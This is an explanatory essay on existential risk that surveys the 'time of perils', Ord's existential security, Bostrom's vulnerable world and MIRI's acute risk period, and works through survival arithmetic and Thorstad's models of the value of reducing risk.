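# How a period of acute existential risk could end, and what it would take for the world to be stable afterwards

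## The idea of a dangerous period that humanity must leave

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

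Several people who study existential risk think that it is unusually high now, and that humanity can't have a long future unless it falls. They think we are partway through a dangerous period, which will end either when the risk falls or when an existential catastrophe happens. Different authors call this period the time of perils, the hinge of history, the precipice or the acute risk period, though these terms don't all mean the same thing.

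Much recent writing is about artificial intelligence (AI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users intend. The fear is that someone will build a very capable AI before anyone knows how to align it.

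### From Sagan to the hinge of history

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined that on many planets life might appear, then intelligence, then science, and very soon afterwards inventions powerful enough to alter a world. Some civilisations limit how these inventions may be used and survive, while others perish.

Sagan's evidence that Earth had reached this point was mostly that people had taken decades to see how dangerous some technologies were. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that they damage the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons were first built in 1945, but scientists didn't understand what a thermonuclear war would do to the whole planet until 1983. Sagan reasoned that the technologies under development in the 1990s probably carried other unrecognized dangers, perhaps worse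 ones.

Hardly anybody has ever lived at a special time, which is a reason to distrust anyone who thinks their own time is special. Sagan discussed a version of this objection from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott assumed only that we are looking at our species from an ordinary moment in its lifespan, and calculated that it should last at least another 12 years and at most another 8 million, with 97.5 per cent confidence in each limit. Sagan replied that we know more about ourselves than our age. Ours is the first species on Earth able to wipe itself out, which makes the near future look worse than Gott's calculation suggests. It is also the first able to settle other worlds, which makes the distant future look better. Sagan admitted he could not predict which ability would matter more.

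The philosopher Derek Parfit had reached a similar view ten years before *Pale Blue Dot*. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he used the phrase "the hinge of history" and claimed that humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. The philosopher William MacAskill collected these passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) and found that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. The only argument MacAskill found is in a talk Parfit gave in Oxford in 2015. Parfit argued there that an asteroid or some other disaster could wipe out a species that lives on one planet, so the danger lasts until people have spread beyond Earth.

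MacAskill distinguished two beliefs that could lie behind talk of a hinge. One is Sagan's, that the risk of extinction is unusually high now. The other is that some technology, most likely AI beyond the human level, will soon let whoever controls it impose their values on the whole of the future. A person can hold either belief without the other. MacAskill concluded that we probably don't live at the most influential time in history, but he measured a time's influence by how much expected good a given sum does when someone spends it straight away. Money that earns 5 per cent a year in real terms grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years, so an altruist needs a strong reason not to invest and wait. A century could therefore be extremely dangerous without being the most influential, for example because nobody yet knows how to make it safer.

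MacAskill also explained that the idea matters only if the danger is temporary, because if risk stays high indefinitely, humanity probably doesn't have a long future to protect. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, states this as a hypothesis that existential risk will remain high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives that long. The drop is a forecast, and evidence about present dangers cannot support it on its own. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

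### Ord's precipice and the one-in-six estimate

Ord gave the idea its fullest treatment. He dates the start of the period to the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, which took place on 16 July 1945, according to the EA Forum. He thinks the risks humans pose to themselves have exceeded natural risks, such as asteroids, since then. The underlying problem is that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord compared the situation to walking along a narrow ledge with a drop on one side and having to reach the far end.

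Ord's best-known illustration is from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American warship was dropping depth charges as warning shots near the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew had been out of radio contact for days and didn't know whether war had begun. The captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have escalated to nuclear war at between 10 and 50 per cent. He thinks a nuclear war would not necessarily end humanity, though, and he estimates the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse over the entire twentieth century at only about one in a hundred.

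In 2020, Ord estimated the existential risk this century at 1 in 6. The largest contributions were 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, with nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Ord's dangerous period begins with the atomic bomb, but more than half of the risk he estimated comes from unaligned AI, which nobody could have built in 1945. He intended the numbers to show only the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes this caveat and raises the concern that readers will anchor on the numbers anyway.

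Ord also uses this estimate to argue that the precipice is unlikely to last more than "a small number of centuries". At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries. The period could end in either safety or ruin, so the arithmetic gives no reason for optimism. Ord is still optimistic, because he thinks human action causes the greatest risks and can also address them.

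Other estimates from the same period are similar or higher, but they measure different things. Thorstad cites a 2008 Oxford conference where participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100. Ord's figure includes some outcomes other than extinction, but not every collapse of civilisation, so the conference's 19 per cent supports his one in six less strongly than it appears to.

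Ord went back over the main risks in a talk in February 2024. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, gave directions of change but no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had moved very far:

- **Climate change: down.** Emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range of standard scenarios. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme cases less likely.
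- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the largest funder of work on arms reduction had pulled out.
- **Pandemics: mixed.** Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, when the fastest before that took ten. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and researchers went on making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.
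- **AI: mixed.** Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values from their training text, and they weren't inherently agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously. Against that, the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

Ord's assessment of AI is the most dated. He expected that developers would be able to make powerful agents out of language models, and they have since done so. The notes to a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, still give his overall risk estimate as roughly one in six, but this may just repeat the figure from his book.

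Not everyone would attribute the largest share of the risk to AI. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article from September 2026, Broad and Metz quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who worries far more about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so. Someone who agreed with Etzioni could still believe in a dangerous period but would attribute it mainly to biology.

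### The acute risk period and the vulnerable world

The phrase "acute risk period" belongs to a narrower argument about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, used it in an appeal for donations. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each stage how it would most likely be reached. It expected that one necessary step would be ending the danger from AGI, which it thought might cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades. MIRI did not say when the period begins, but since the danger comes from AGI, it becomes acute once somebody can build such a system.

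Others have since used the term more broadly. The entry on the forum LessWrong applies it to the whole period in which it is possible to destroy civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AGI, until a mature humanity has spread across the stars. The term can therefore refer to a few decades or several centuries, depending on who uses it.

Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, made the start of the dangerous period depend on what people happen to invent. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery, some people would have used one, and governments would have had no good way to stop them. The period of vulnerability would have begun when someone discovered how to make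 one.

The danger depends on the society as well as the technology. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" is a world like ours, with limited preventive policing, limited global governance, and people with a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Real nuclear weapons count as a grey ball because the material for them is so hard to produce. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He sets the threshold for disaster well below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

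| | When the danger begins | What drives it | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | The first atomic test, in 1945 | Power growing faster than wisdom | Existential risk becomes low and stays low |
| MIRI | When someone can build AGI | AGI that its developers can't yet align | A technology that removes the immediate danger from AGI |
| Bostrom | When someone invents a sufficiently destructive and accessible technology | Easy destruction under weak policing and governance | Affordable protection, or loss of the ability to cause the destruction |

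Bostrom also calls the world "stabilized" with respect to a vulnerability that remains open if policing and governance keep it from leading to a catastrophe.

These differences matter when judging a proposed way out. Reliable worldwide control over AGI would end the acute risk period as MIRI understands it, but Ord would still worry about engineered pandemics. A cheap defence against engineered viruses would remove one of Bostrom's vulnerabilities but do very little about AGI. On Bostrom's account, a world that has dealt with one black ball can still draw another.

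### Safety first, decisions later

Still, Ord and MIRI agree on the order of steps. Ord's strategy for humanity, quoted in *What is existential security?*, is to reach safety first, then reflect at length on what kind of future would be best, and only then work to achieve it. MIRI's version, three years earlier, was to end the acute risk period, then have a stable period, then reach good long-run outcomes. MacAskill also put reducing extinction risk first in a 2018 interview.

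Ord and MIRI give somewhat different reasons. Ord stresses that humanity can't learn from existential catastrophes by trial and error, so protection has to come before the first one. MIRI was more concerned about haste. It expected people who made irreversible decisions about the long-term future under strong time pressure to get them catastrophically wrong, and it wanted the stable period to give them time to develop better judgement and solve the alignment problem in full. Ord also wants the first stage to establish lasting safeguards as well as end the immediate danger, whereas MIRI's first stage only has to provide enough time for the second.

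The sequence works only if people can end the danger without also deciding the long-run future. That may be hard, because a government or company powerful enough to stop everyone else from destroying the world might also be powerful enough to decide what happens afterwards. The proposed ways to end the danger differ a lot in how much power they would give anyone.

One proposal for ending the dangerous period is that the world grows rich enough to want more safety and to pay for it. Another relies on better institutions, protective technology and settlements beyond Earth, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. A third would have governments police dangerous technology worldwide. Some people at MIRI and elsewhere expect that a single project will have to use a powerful technology, probably AGI, to end the danger in one step. Their critics would rather see many people and institutions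 bring about the same change. The last proposal is for countries to agree to halt dangerous AI development until someone knows how to do it safely.

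## What it means for the world to be stable

Ord, Bostrom and MIRI each have a term for the condition they want the world to reach once the immediate danger is under control. The terms cover different dangers and lengths of time, so a world could be stable in one of these senses but not another.

### Three definitions

Ord's term for this kind of stability is existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It covers all existential risks together, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and it has no end date. Some risk can remain, since Ord thinks that eliminating it is impossible and that trying to might do harm. He cares about the total risk over humanity's whole future, which he compares to a budget that has to last for all future generations.

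Ord divides the work into preserving humanity's potential, which means getting through the dangers of the next few decades, and protecting it, which means building safeguards against all the later ones. He compares the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure that fire is never again a serious threat. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that existential security involves both. If people narrowly avoided a disaster with AI and then went back to inventing things as carelessly as before, they would have preserved their potential without protecting it. Ord doesn't think anyone has to foresee every future risk, as long as humanity reliably takes new risks seriously from the start and then manages or avoids them.

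Bostrom's definition is much narrower, because it applies to one vulnerability at a time. In his story of a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, the vulnerability opens when someone discovers how to make the bomb, and closes when people find affordable protection or lose the ability to make it. While it is open, the world is "stabilized" if people have left the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that prevents a catastrophe. For example, a student could still know how to build the bomb, but the police would reliably arrive before it was finished. Bostrom suspects that nuclear explosions may be impossible to protect against. If so, and if technology never regresses, the vulnerability stays open and the policing has to work for ever.

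The requirements for leaving the default condition depend on the danger. Preventive policing can stop a lone bomb-maker but does little about an arms race between states, because that requires some authority above them. Bostrom also discusses a general ability to stabilise the world against most vulnerabilities, which would need both. This is closer to what Ord has in mind. But Bostrom's standard doesn't require the authority to be good, or even legitimate. He accepts that, for the purposes of his argument, a single superpower able to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

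MIRI's "stable period" is a time in which people can reach "robustly good conclusions" about the long-run future. MIRI didn't specify how long it should last or how much risk is acceptable, so the period has to last until people reach those conclusions.

Only Ord requires safety from every existential risk for the whole of the future, but he accepts any way of reducing the risk. A device that made everyone immune to engineered viruses would add to existential security even if governance stayed the same. In Bostrom's terms, the device would close a vulnerability, while stabilising one would mean changing policing, governance or the range of people's motives. Bostrom is stricter than Ord about the size of the disaster. His threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, so a pandemic that killed a fifth would be a failure of stabilisation, but it need not be an existential catastrophe if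 the survivors recovered. Only MIRI requires people to learn something, so ten thousand safe years in which nobody got wiser would be useless for its purpose, though they would satisfy Bostrom and might satisfy Ord.

### The arithmetic of survival

"Low and stays low" turns out to be a demanding condition. Let r₁ be the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first century, r₂ the chance of one in the second century if there was none in the first, and so on. The chance of getting through n centuries is then

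(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

This number can never rise, so long-run survival depends on whether it falls to zero or levels off above zero. If no single century is certain to bring catastrophe, it levels off above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

The proof starts from the fact that 1 − r is at most e^(−r) for any risk r. The chance of survival is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, so it goes to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks must eventually fall below one half, and from then on 1 − r is at least e^(−2r), so the later factors can't reduce the product to zero.

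A civilisation with a constant existential risk of 0.1 per cent per century would be doing very well by current standards, since Ord gave that figure for nuclear war alone in the present century. Its chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, would still be only about 0.005 per cent (0.999 to the power of 10,000). On average it would last 100,000 years.

Now suppose risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These risks add up to only 20 per cent over all time. The product 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … levels off at about 0.81, so this civilisation has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

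The civilisation with constant risk is more likely to survive than the second one for about the first 20,000 years. Its risk in the first century is a hundred times smaller, and after a thousand years it has a 99 per cent chance of still existing, against 81 per cent for the second. It eventually loses this lead only because its risk never falls.

Falling risk isn't enough either. Suppose the risk in each century is 10 per cent divided by the number of the century, so it is 10 per cent in the first, 5 per cent in the second, 3.3 per cent in the third, and so on. The risk approaches zero, but too slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite sum. A civilisation facing this risk has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, and its chance of lasting for ever is zero. Anders Sandberg (2017) likewise concludes in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that indefinite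 survival is possible if risk decreases fast enough.

Ord gives the example of an existential risk that starts at 1 per cent per century. If the risk stayed there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already existed. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because some work, such as building institutions that manage risk, lowers the danger in many later centuries at once, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to discover.

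The requirement is weaker if the future has an end. If nothing could survive beyond a trillion years anyway, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1 per cent. A constant risk is therefore compatible with existential security, but only if it is extremely small.

### State risk and transition risk

The arithmetic treats every century's risk alike, but risks build up in different ways. A state risk lasts as long as humanity remains in some condition. A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

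Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. Until people learn to deflect them, the total chance of a large one hitting the Earth grows with every year that passes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, set a limit on how large such natural risks can be. They assumed a constant yearly risk and calculated how likely *Homo sapiens* would have been to survive the 200,000 years it has existed. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance would have been about one in a million, so they all but ruled out anything higher. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten. The genus *Homo* has survived for some two million years, which lowers the likely limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

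One objection is that only a species that had survived could do this calculation, so a long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this and found that if the risk had been very high, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so quickly, and would therefore have a short record. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limits. The argument fails if scientists take a long and almost fixed amount of time to evolve, which they consider implausible.

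Even the lowest of these limits isn't low enough for existential security. A constant yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would leave humanity about a one-in-three chance of lasting another million years. The true natural risk may be much smaller, since the figure is only an upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the survival record gives no reassurance about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

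The creation of the first superintelligence is the usual example of a transition risk. The danger comes from making the change, so taking twice as long over it doesn't generally double the risk and may well lower it.

Sandberg shows the difference on a graph of humanity's chance of survival over time, drawn on a logarithmic scale. A constant state risk makes the line slope steadily downwards, and a transition risk makes it drop once. Reducing a state risk early flattens the line sooner, so it does more good than an equal reduction later. The date of a transition doesn't affect the chance of surviving into the distant future if the transition is equally dangerous whenever it happens and doesn't change the other risks.

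Both conditions could easily fail for superintelligence. Suppose the transition to it carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that an aligned superintelligence would end other risks that total 1 per cent per century. Waiting a century would then improve humanity's chances only if the delay brought the transition risk below about 9.1 per cent. A safety researcher should therefore want to wait if they expected a century of work to halve the risk, but not if they expected it to achieve nothing.

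*State vs. step risk* also concludes that most of the danger must lie in transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks, human-made risks are mostly transition risks, and human-made risks are larger. This seems too quick. Nuclear weapons are human-made, but the danger from them lasts as long as the arsenals do. AGI could also become a state risk. If the first developers build an aligned system and do nothing to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one, the world faces the same danger again with every new developer. MIRI describes acute risk as lasting for a period, rather than a moment, for much the same reason.

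### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly in how they classify worlds that are stable in some respect but that few people would want to live in or would trust to last.

| | Existential security (Ord) | "Stabilized" (Bostrom) | "Stable period" (MIRI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent world tyranny | No, it is itself a catastrophe | Yes, against whatever dangers it suppresses | No, unless people can still reach and act on better conclusions |
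| Mutual nuclear deterrence | No | No, the default condition remains | Only if something else has ended the danger from AGI |
| 20-year moratorium on superintelligence | No | Yes, against superintelligence, while it holds | Yes, if 20 years is long enough |
| Technological collapse | No | No, though the vulnerability may close for a time | No |

A world government that watched everyone could be extremely good at preventing engineered pandemics and nuclear war. By Bostrom's definition, it would have stabilised the world against both, even if it were a permanent tyranny. But Bostrom also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

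Ord avoids the problem by counting an inescapable dystopia, which he also calls a world in chains, as an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, likewise gives a stable global totalitarian regime as an example of an existential catastrophe without extinction. In the survival arithmetic above, r stands for existential risk, so a tyranny counts as failure from the day it becomes permanent. If r stood only for the risk of extinction, a tyranny that lasted a billion years would score very well.

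Nobody living under such a regime could be sure that it was permanent. A tyranny that falls after 300 years may be horrific without being an existential catastrophe. It is somewhat reassuring that a regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of collapse per century would almost certainly collapse eventually. To last forever, a regime would have to keep becoming harder to overthrow.

**Mutual nuclear deterrence.** Nuclear strategists speak of "strategic stability" when neither side can gain much by striking first. Bostrom recounts that the superpowers had reached this point by the mid-1960s, when both could be fairly sure of retaliating after a surprise attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. Before that, American war plans had leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis.

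But no authority stood above the two superpowers, so the world was still in the semi-anarchic default condition. Secure retaliation helped to prevent one of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes, in which a country can safely launch a first strike. Better submarine tracking could create that vulnerability, and may already have come close to doing so. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

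Experts disagree about how risky the Cold War was. Bostrom cites one estimate that puts the chance of avoiding nuclear war at below 50 per cent, but also mentions the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low. The Cuban missile crisis is a reason to doubt that deterrence can be relied on for centuries. Deterrence works by giving leaders who think clearly a reason to hold back, but the men aboard B-59, the submarine whose captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, were in no state to do so. According to Ord, the ventilator had broken, the temperature was between 45 and 60°C, and crew members were passing out from the carbon dioxide.

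For Ord, deterrence leaves humanity with a permanent state risk, and that risk may grow. He rated the existential risk from nuclear war low partly because no known mechanism would let a war with current arsenals cause extinction, but in 2024 he thought the arsenals would probably start to grow again. Deterrence also doesn't address AGI, so it can't by itself bring about MIRI's stable period. Even if deterrence held forever, it would do so by threatening whole populations with annihilation.

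**A 20-year moratorium.** Some current proposals would stop or slow the development of superintelligence for a limited time. *A Narrow Path*, a plan addressed to policymakers, aims to prevent anyone from building it for the next 20 years. The plan calls this phase "Safety" and only the next one "Stability", when international institutions keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development. A ban that would collapse at the first serious dispute isn't stable in any of the three senses, even while it is working.

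If the moratorium does hold for the full 20 years, Bostrom could call the world stabilised against superintelligence during that time, though one might equally say that the vulnerability hadn't yet emerged. The moratorium would still fall well short of existential security. It wouldn't address the other risks, and if development resumed afterwards with nothing learned, humanity would face the same transition risk 20 years later, or possibly a larger one, because better computers might let developers move faster.

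MIRI's definition fits this case best, because the value of a moratorium depends on how people use the time. MIRI's *Summary* of its later work on AI governance describes a long-term moratorium as time to understand AI well enough to solve the safety problems, and to adapt to a world with advanced AI. Twenty years may or may not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids this problem by tying the end of its proposed halt to progress on safety instead of a date, and allows that this could take decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a more modest proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

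A moratorium also delays whatever good superintelligence would do. MIRI would partly offset this by allowing narrow AI systems that work on biology and medicine. Bostrom argues that halting all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, in the form of permanent stagnation. A 20-year ban on one technology would do far less harm than that, but a broad ban with no way to end it could be such a catastrophe.

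**Technological collapse.** Bostrom counts technological regress as one way a vulnerability can close. If civilisation fell so far that nobody could make a nuclear weapon or a computer, the dangers from both could end. He adds that the world might still be vulnerable if enough finished weapons remained after people had forgotten how to make new ones.

Closing a vulnerability this way defeats the purpose, because a collapse this deep would itself pass Bostrom's threshold for disaster. The vulnerability might also reopen. In his story of the easily made bomb, the survivors remember how to make it and pass the knowledge down, and the danger returns as soon as their descendants can make sheet glass and electric generators again.

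On Ord's view, the collapse is an existential catastrophe if it has ruined the environment so badly that people must live as foragers forever. If they can rebuild, they will eventually reach the same dangerous technologies again. Until then, they will have no way to deflect an asteroid, so they will face natural risks at full strength. They will also have lost much of the knowledge that MIRI wanted people to build up during a stable period.

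## How soon the danger must end and how low risk must fall

Ord wants existential risk to become low and stay low, but that leaves open how soon it has to fall. If humanity avoids one disaster but dies in another a century later, avoiding the first gains it only a century.

Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, described a simple model in which reducing the risk is very valuable, but not overwhelmingly so. Tom Adamczewski developed the model in an unpublished manuscript, as did Thorstad (2023) in *High risk, low reward*, the published version of the 2022 working paper on the time of perils. Many supporters of work on existential risk believe it is astronomically more valuable than, say, work on poverty. Thorstad asked what would have to be true for them to be right, and concluded that the danger must end soon and the world must then be extremely safe.

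### A world that never becomes safer

Ord's model has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The chance of an existential catastrophe is the same in every century, r. And every such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Since the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

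Thorstad mostly uses a risk of 20 per cent per century, close to Ord's one in six. At that level, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times as much at 0.1 per cent.

Suppose someone can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, but can't affect later centuries. If f is 10 per cent, a risk of 20 per cent becomes 18 per cent. This reduction is worth only fv, which in this example is a tenth of the value of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century.

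This is because the reduction raises the chance of getting through the century by fr, and getting through it is worth v/r, counting this century and all the ones that might follow. The product is fv, because r cancels out. For example, halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, but survivors can expect only five centuries, including this one. Halving a risk of 2 per cent adds only one percentage point, but survivors can expect 50 centuries, so both reductions are worth half a century.

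If we measure risk reduction in percentage points instead of as a fraction of the existing risk, it is less valuable when risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only half a year when the risk is 20 per cent.

Thorstad also tried the more generous assumption that future centuries will be better than ours, with more people living longer and happier lives. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as the present one, a 10 per cent reduction in a 20 per cent risk is worth 4.5v, which is more than 0.1v but hardly astronomical. With the same growth and a risk of only 0.2 per cent, a 10 per cent reduction is worth 49,950v, because humanity is much more likely to reach the valuable centuries. *High risk, low reward* also considers value growing with n³, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a fixed speed. The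 10 per cent reduction in a 20 per cent risk is then worth about 60v.

An action might also reduce risk in every future century. Permanently cutting the risk per century by 10 per cent, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth five-ninths of a century. Even a permanent cut of 90 per cent, to 2 per cent, is worth only 45 centuries, because an existential catastrophe would still come fairly soon at that level of risk.

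### A short danger followed by a long safety

The result changes a great deal if the danger is temporary. Suppose risk stays at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a lower level, rₗ, for ever. By the same sum as before, the future after the danger is worth

V_safe = v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ

Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f still raises the chance of getting through the century by fr. But the survivors now have more to look forward to. They have whatever they can expect from the dangerous centuries, and they also have a chance of (1 − r)^(N−1) of surviving the rest of the danger and reaching safety. Together these are worth

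v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r + (1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe

Multiplying by fr gives the value of the cut:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe

The first part covers the dangerous period and never exceeds fv, so the value can be large only if the second part is large.

Take a danger that lasts two centuries, with r at 20 per cent and f at 10 per cent. The first part is 0.036v and the second is 0.016 times V_safe. If later risk is 1 per cent per century, V_safe is 99v and the cut is worth about 1.6v. If later risk is 0.1 per cent, V_safe is 999v and the cut is worth about 16v. At 0.01 per cent it is worth about 160v. (Thorstad's prose attaches the 160 to a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his table and formula both give 0.01 per cent.)

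The next table gives Thorstad's results for longer periods of danger, with humanity's chance of surviving each period in the bottom row.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |
| Chance of surviving the danger | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.0014% |

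At a risk of 20 per cent per century, each extra century of danger reduces the second part of the formula by a fifth, so that part roughly halves every three centuries. Making the later world ten times safer multiplies it by about ten, which makes up for about ten more centuries of danger. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, none of the later risks in the table makes a visible difference, because almost certainly nobody will be left to benefit from a safer world.

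*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, but who will have a long and happy life if they survive it. They should try hard to survive. If they faced the same daily risk for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had.

Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk generally weakens the case for reducing it, but his formula gives the opposite result if the danger ends soon enough. If the danger lasts two centuries, a 10 per cent cut is worth about eight times as much at a risk of 20 per cent as at a risk of 2 per cent, but if it lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth only about a fifth as much at the higher risk. For a given N, the second part of the formula is largest when r is 1/N. So someone who expects all the danger to come in this century can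 consistently think that the risk is very high and that this makes reducing it more important.

### How low is low enough?

A later risk of 1 per cent per century would be far below 20 per cent, but still too high to give these large values. Even if the danger ended after this century, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth just two centuries. With a later risk of 0.01 per cent per century, humanity would last another million years on average, and the same cut would be worth 200 centuries. To last a billion years on average, humanity would need a risk of about 1 in 10 million per century.

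Ord estimates that the natural risk over the next century, from asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like, is also 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent. If he is right, reaching the bottom row of the table means eliminating practically all the risk that humans create. Going lower would require reducing natural risks as well.

The model also assumes that risk never rises again. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a Rethink Priorities report by Muñoz Morán, relaxes this and several other assumptions. Adding a second dangerous period after an interval of safety reduced the value of an action to reduce risk by only about a fifth or a quarter in most cases. One relapse has a fairly small effect because humanity would probably survive it, but an endless series would be much worse. A 20 per cent risk that came back once every 10,000 years would shorten the future about as much as a constant risk of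 0.22 per cent per century, even if the world were perfectly safe in between.

Muñoz Morán also measured time in years instead of centuries, since most policies don't reduce risk for a whole century. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk of extinction is 20 per cent over the next hundred years and about 1 per cent per century afterwards. An action that halves the risk for the next five years is then worth about 29 years of a world like ours. An action's value depends much more on how quickly the future improves than on whether there is a second dangerous period. With a single period of danger, an action is worth millions of times more if value grows with the cube of time than if it stays constant.

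All these values are finite because risk settles at some level above zero. If risk keeps falling towards zero, they may be infinite. For example, if the risk in each century is 10 per cent divided by the number of the century, a civilisation is certain to die out eventually, but its expected lifespan is infinite. A very long expected future therefore requires weaker conditions than lasting survival does.

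### Is a lasting fall in risk too much to expect?

This arithmetic doesn't show that risk will fall, and Thorstad doubts that it will. Pessimists think risk is high because people have invented very destructive technologies. Future technologies will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. A pessimist who expects it to fall needs a further reason to think that people will soon learn to manage what they invent. Thorstad considered arguments from growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space, and found none of them strong enough.

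Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, divides the hypothesis into four claims: existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century; it will drop quickly within a few centuries; it will drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000; and it will then stay low, with no exceptions, for something like a million or a billion years. The hypothesis requires all four to be true. Thorstad thinks we should start by giving this combination a very low probability, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to raise it much.

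Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the alternatives are surprising too. Humans have survived far too long to have faced a 20 per cent risk in every past century, so anyone who accepts that figure for this century must believe that risk has recently risen enormously. It isn't obvious why they should then assume by default that it will stay high permanently. Many everyday dangers rise sharply and then pass. Someone with a serious infection, for example, usually dies or recovers rather than facing the same high risk every week for decades.

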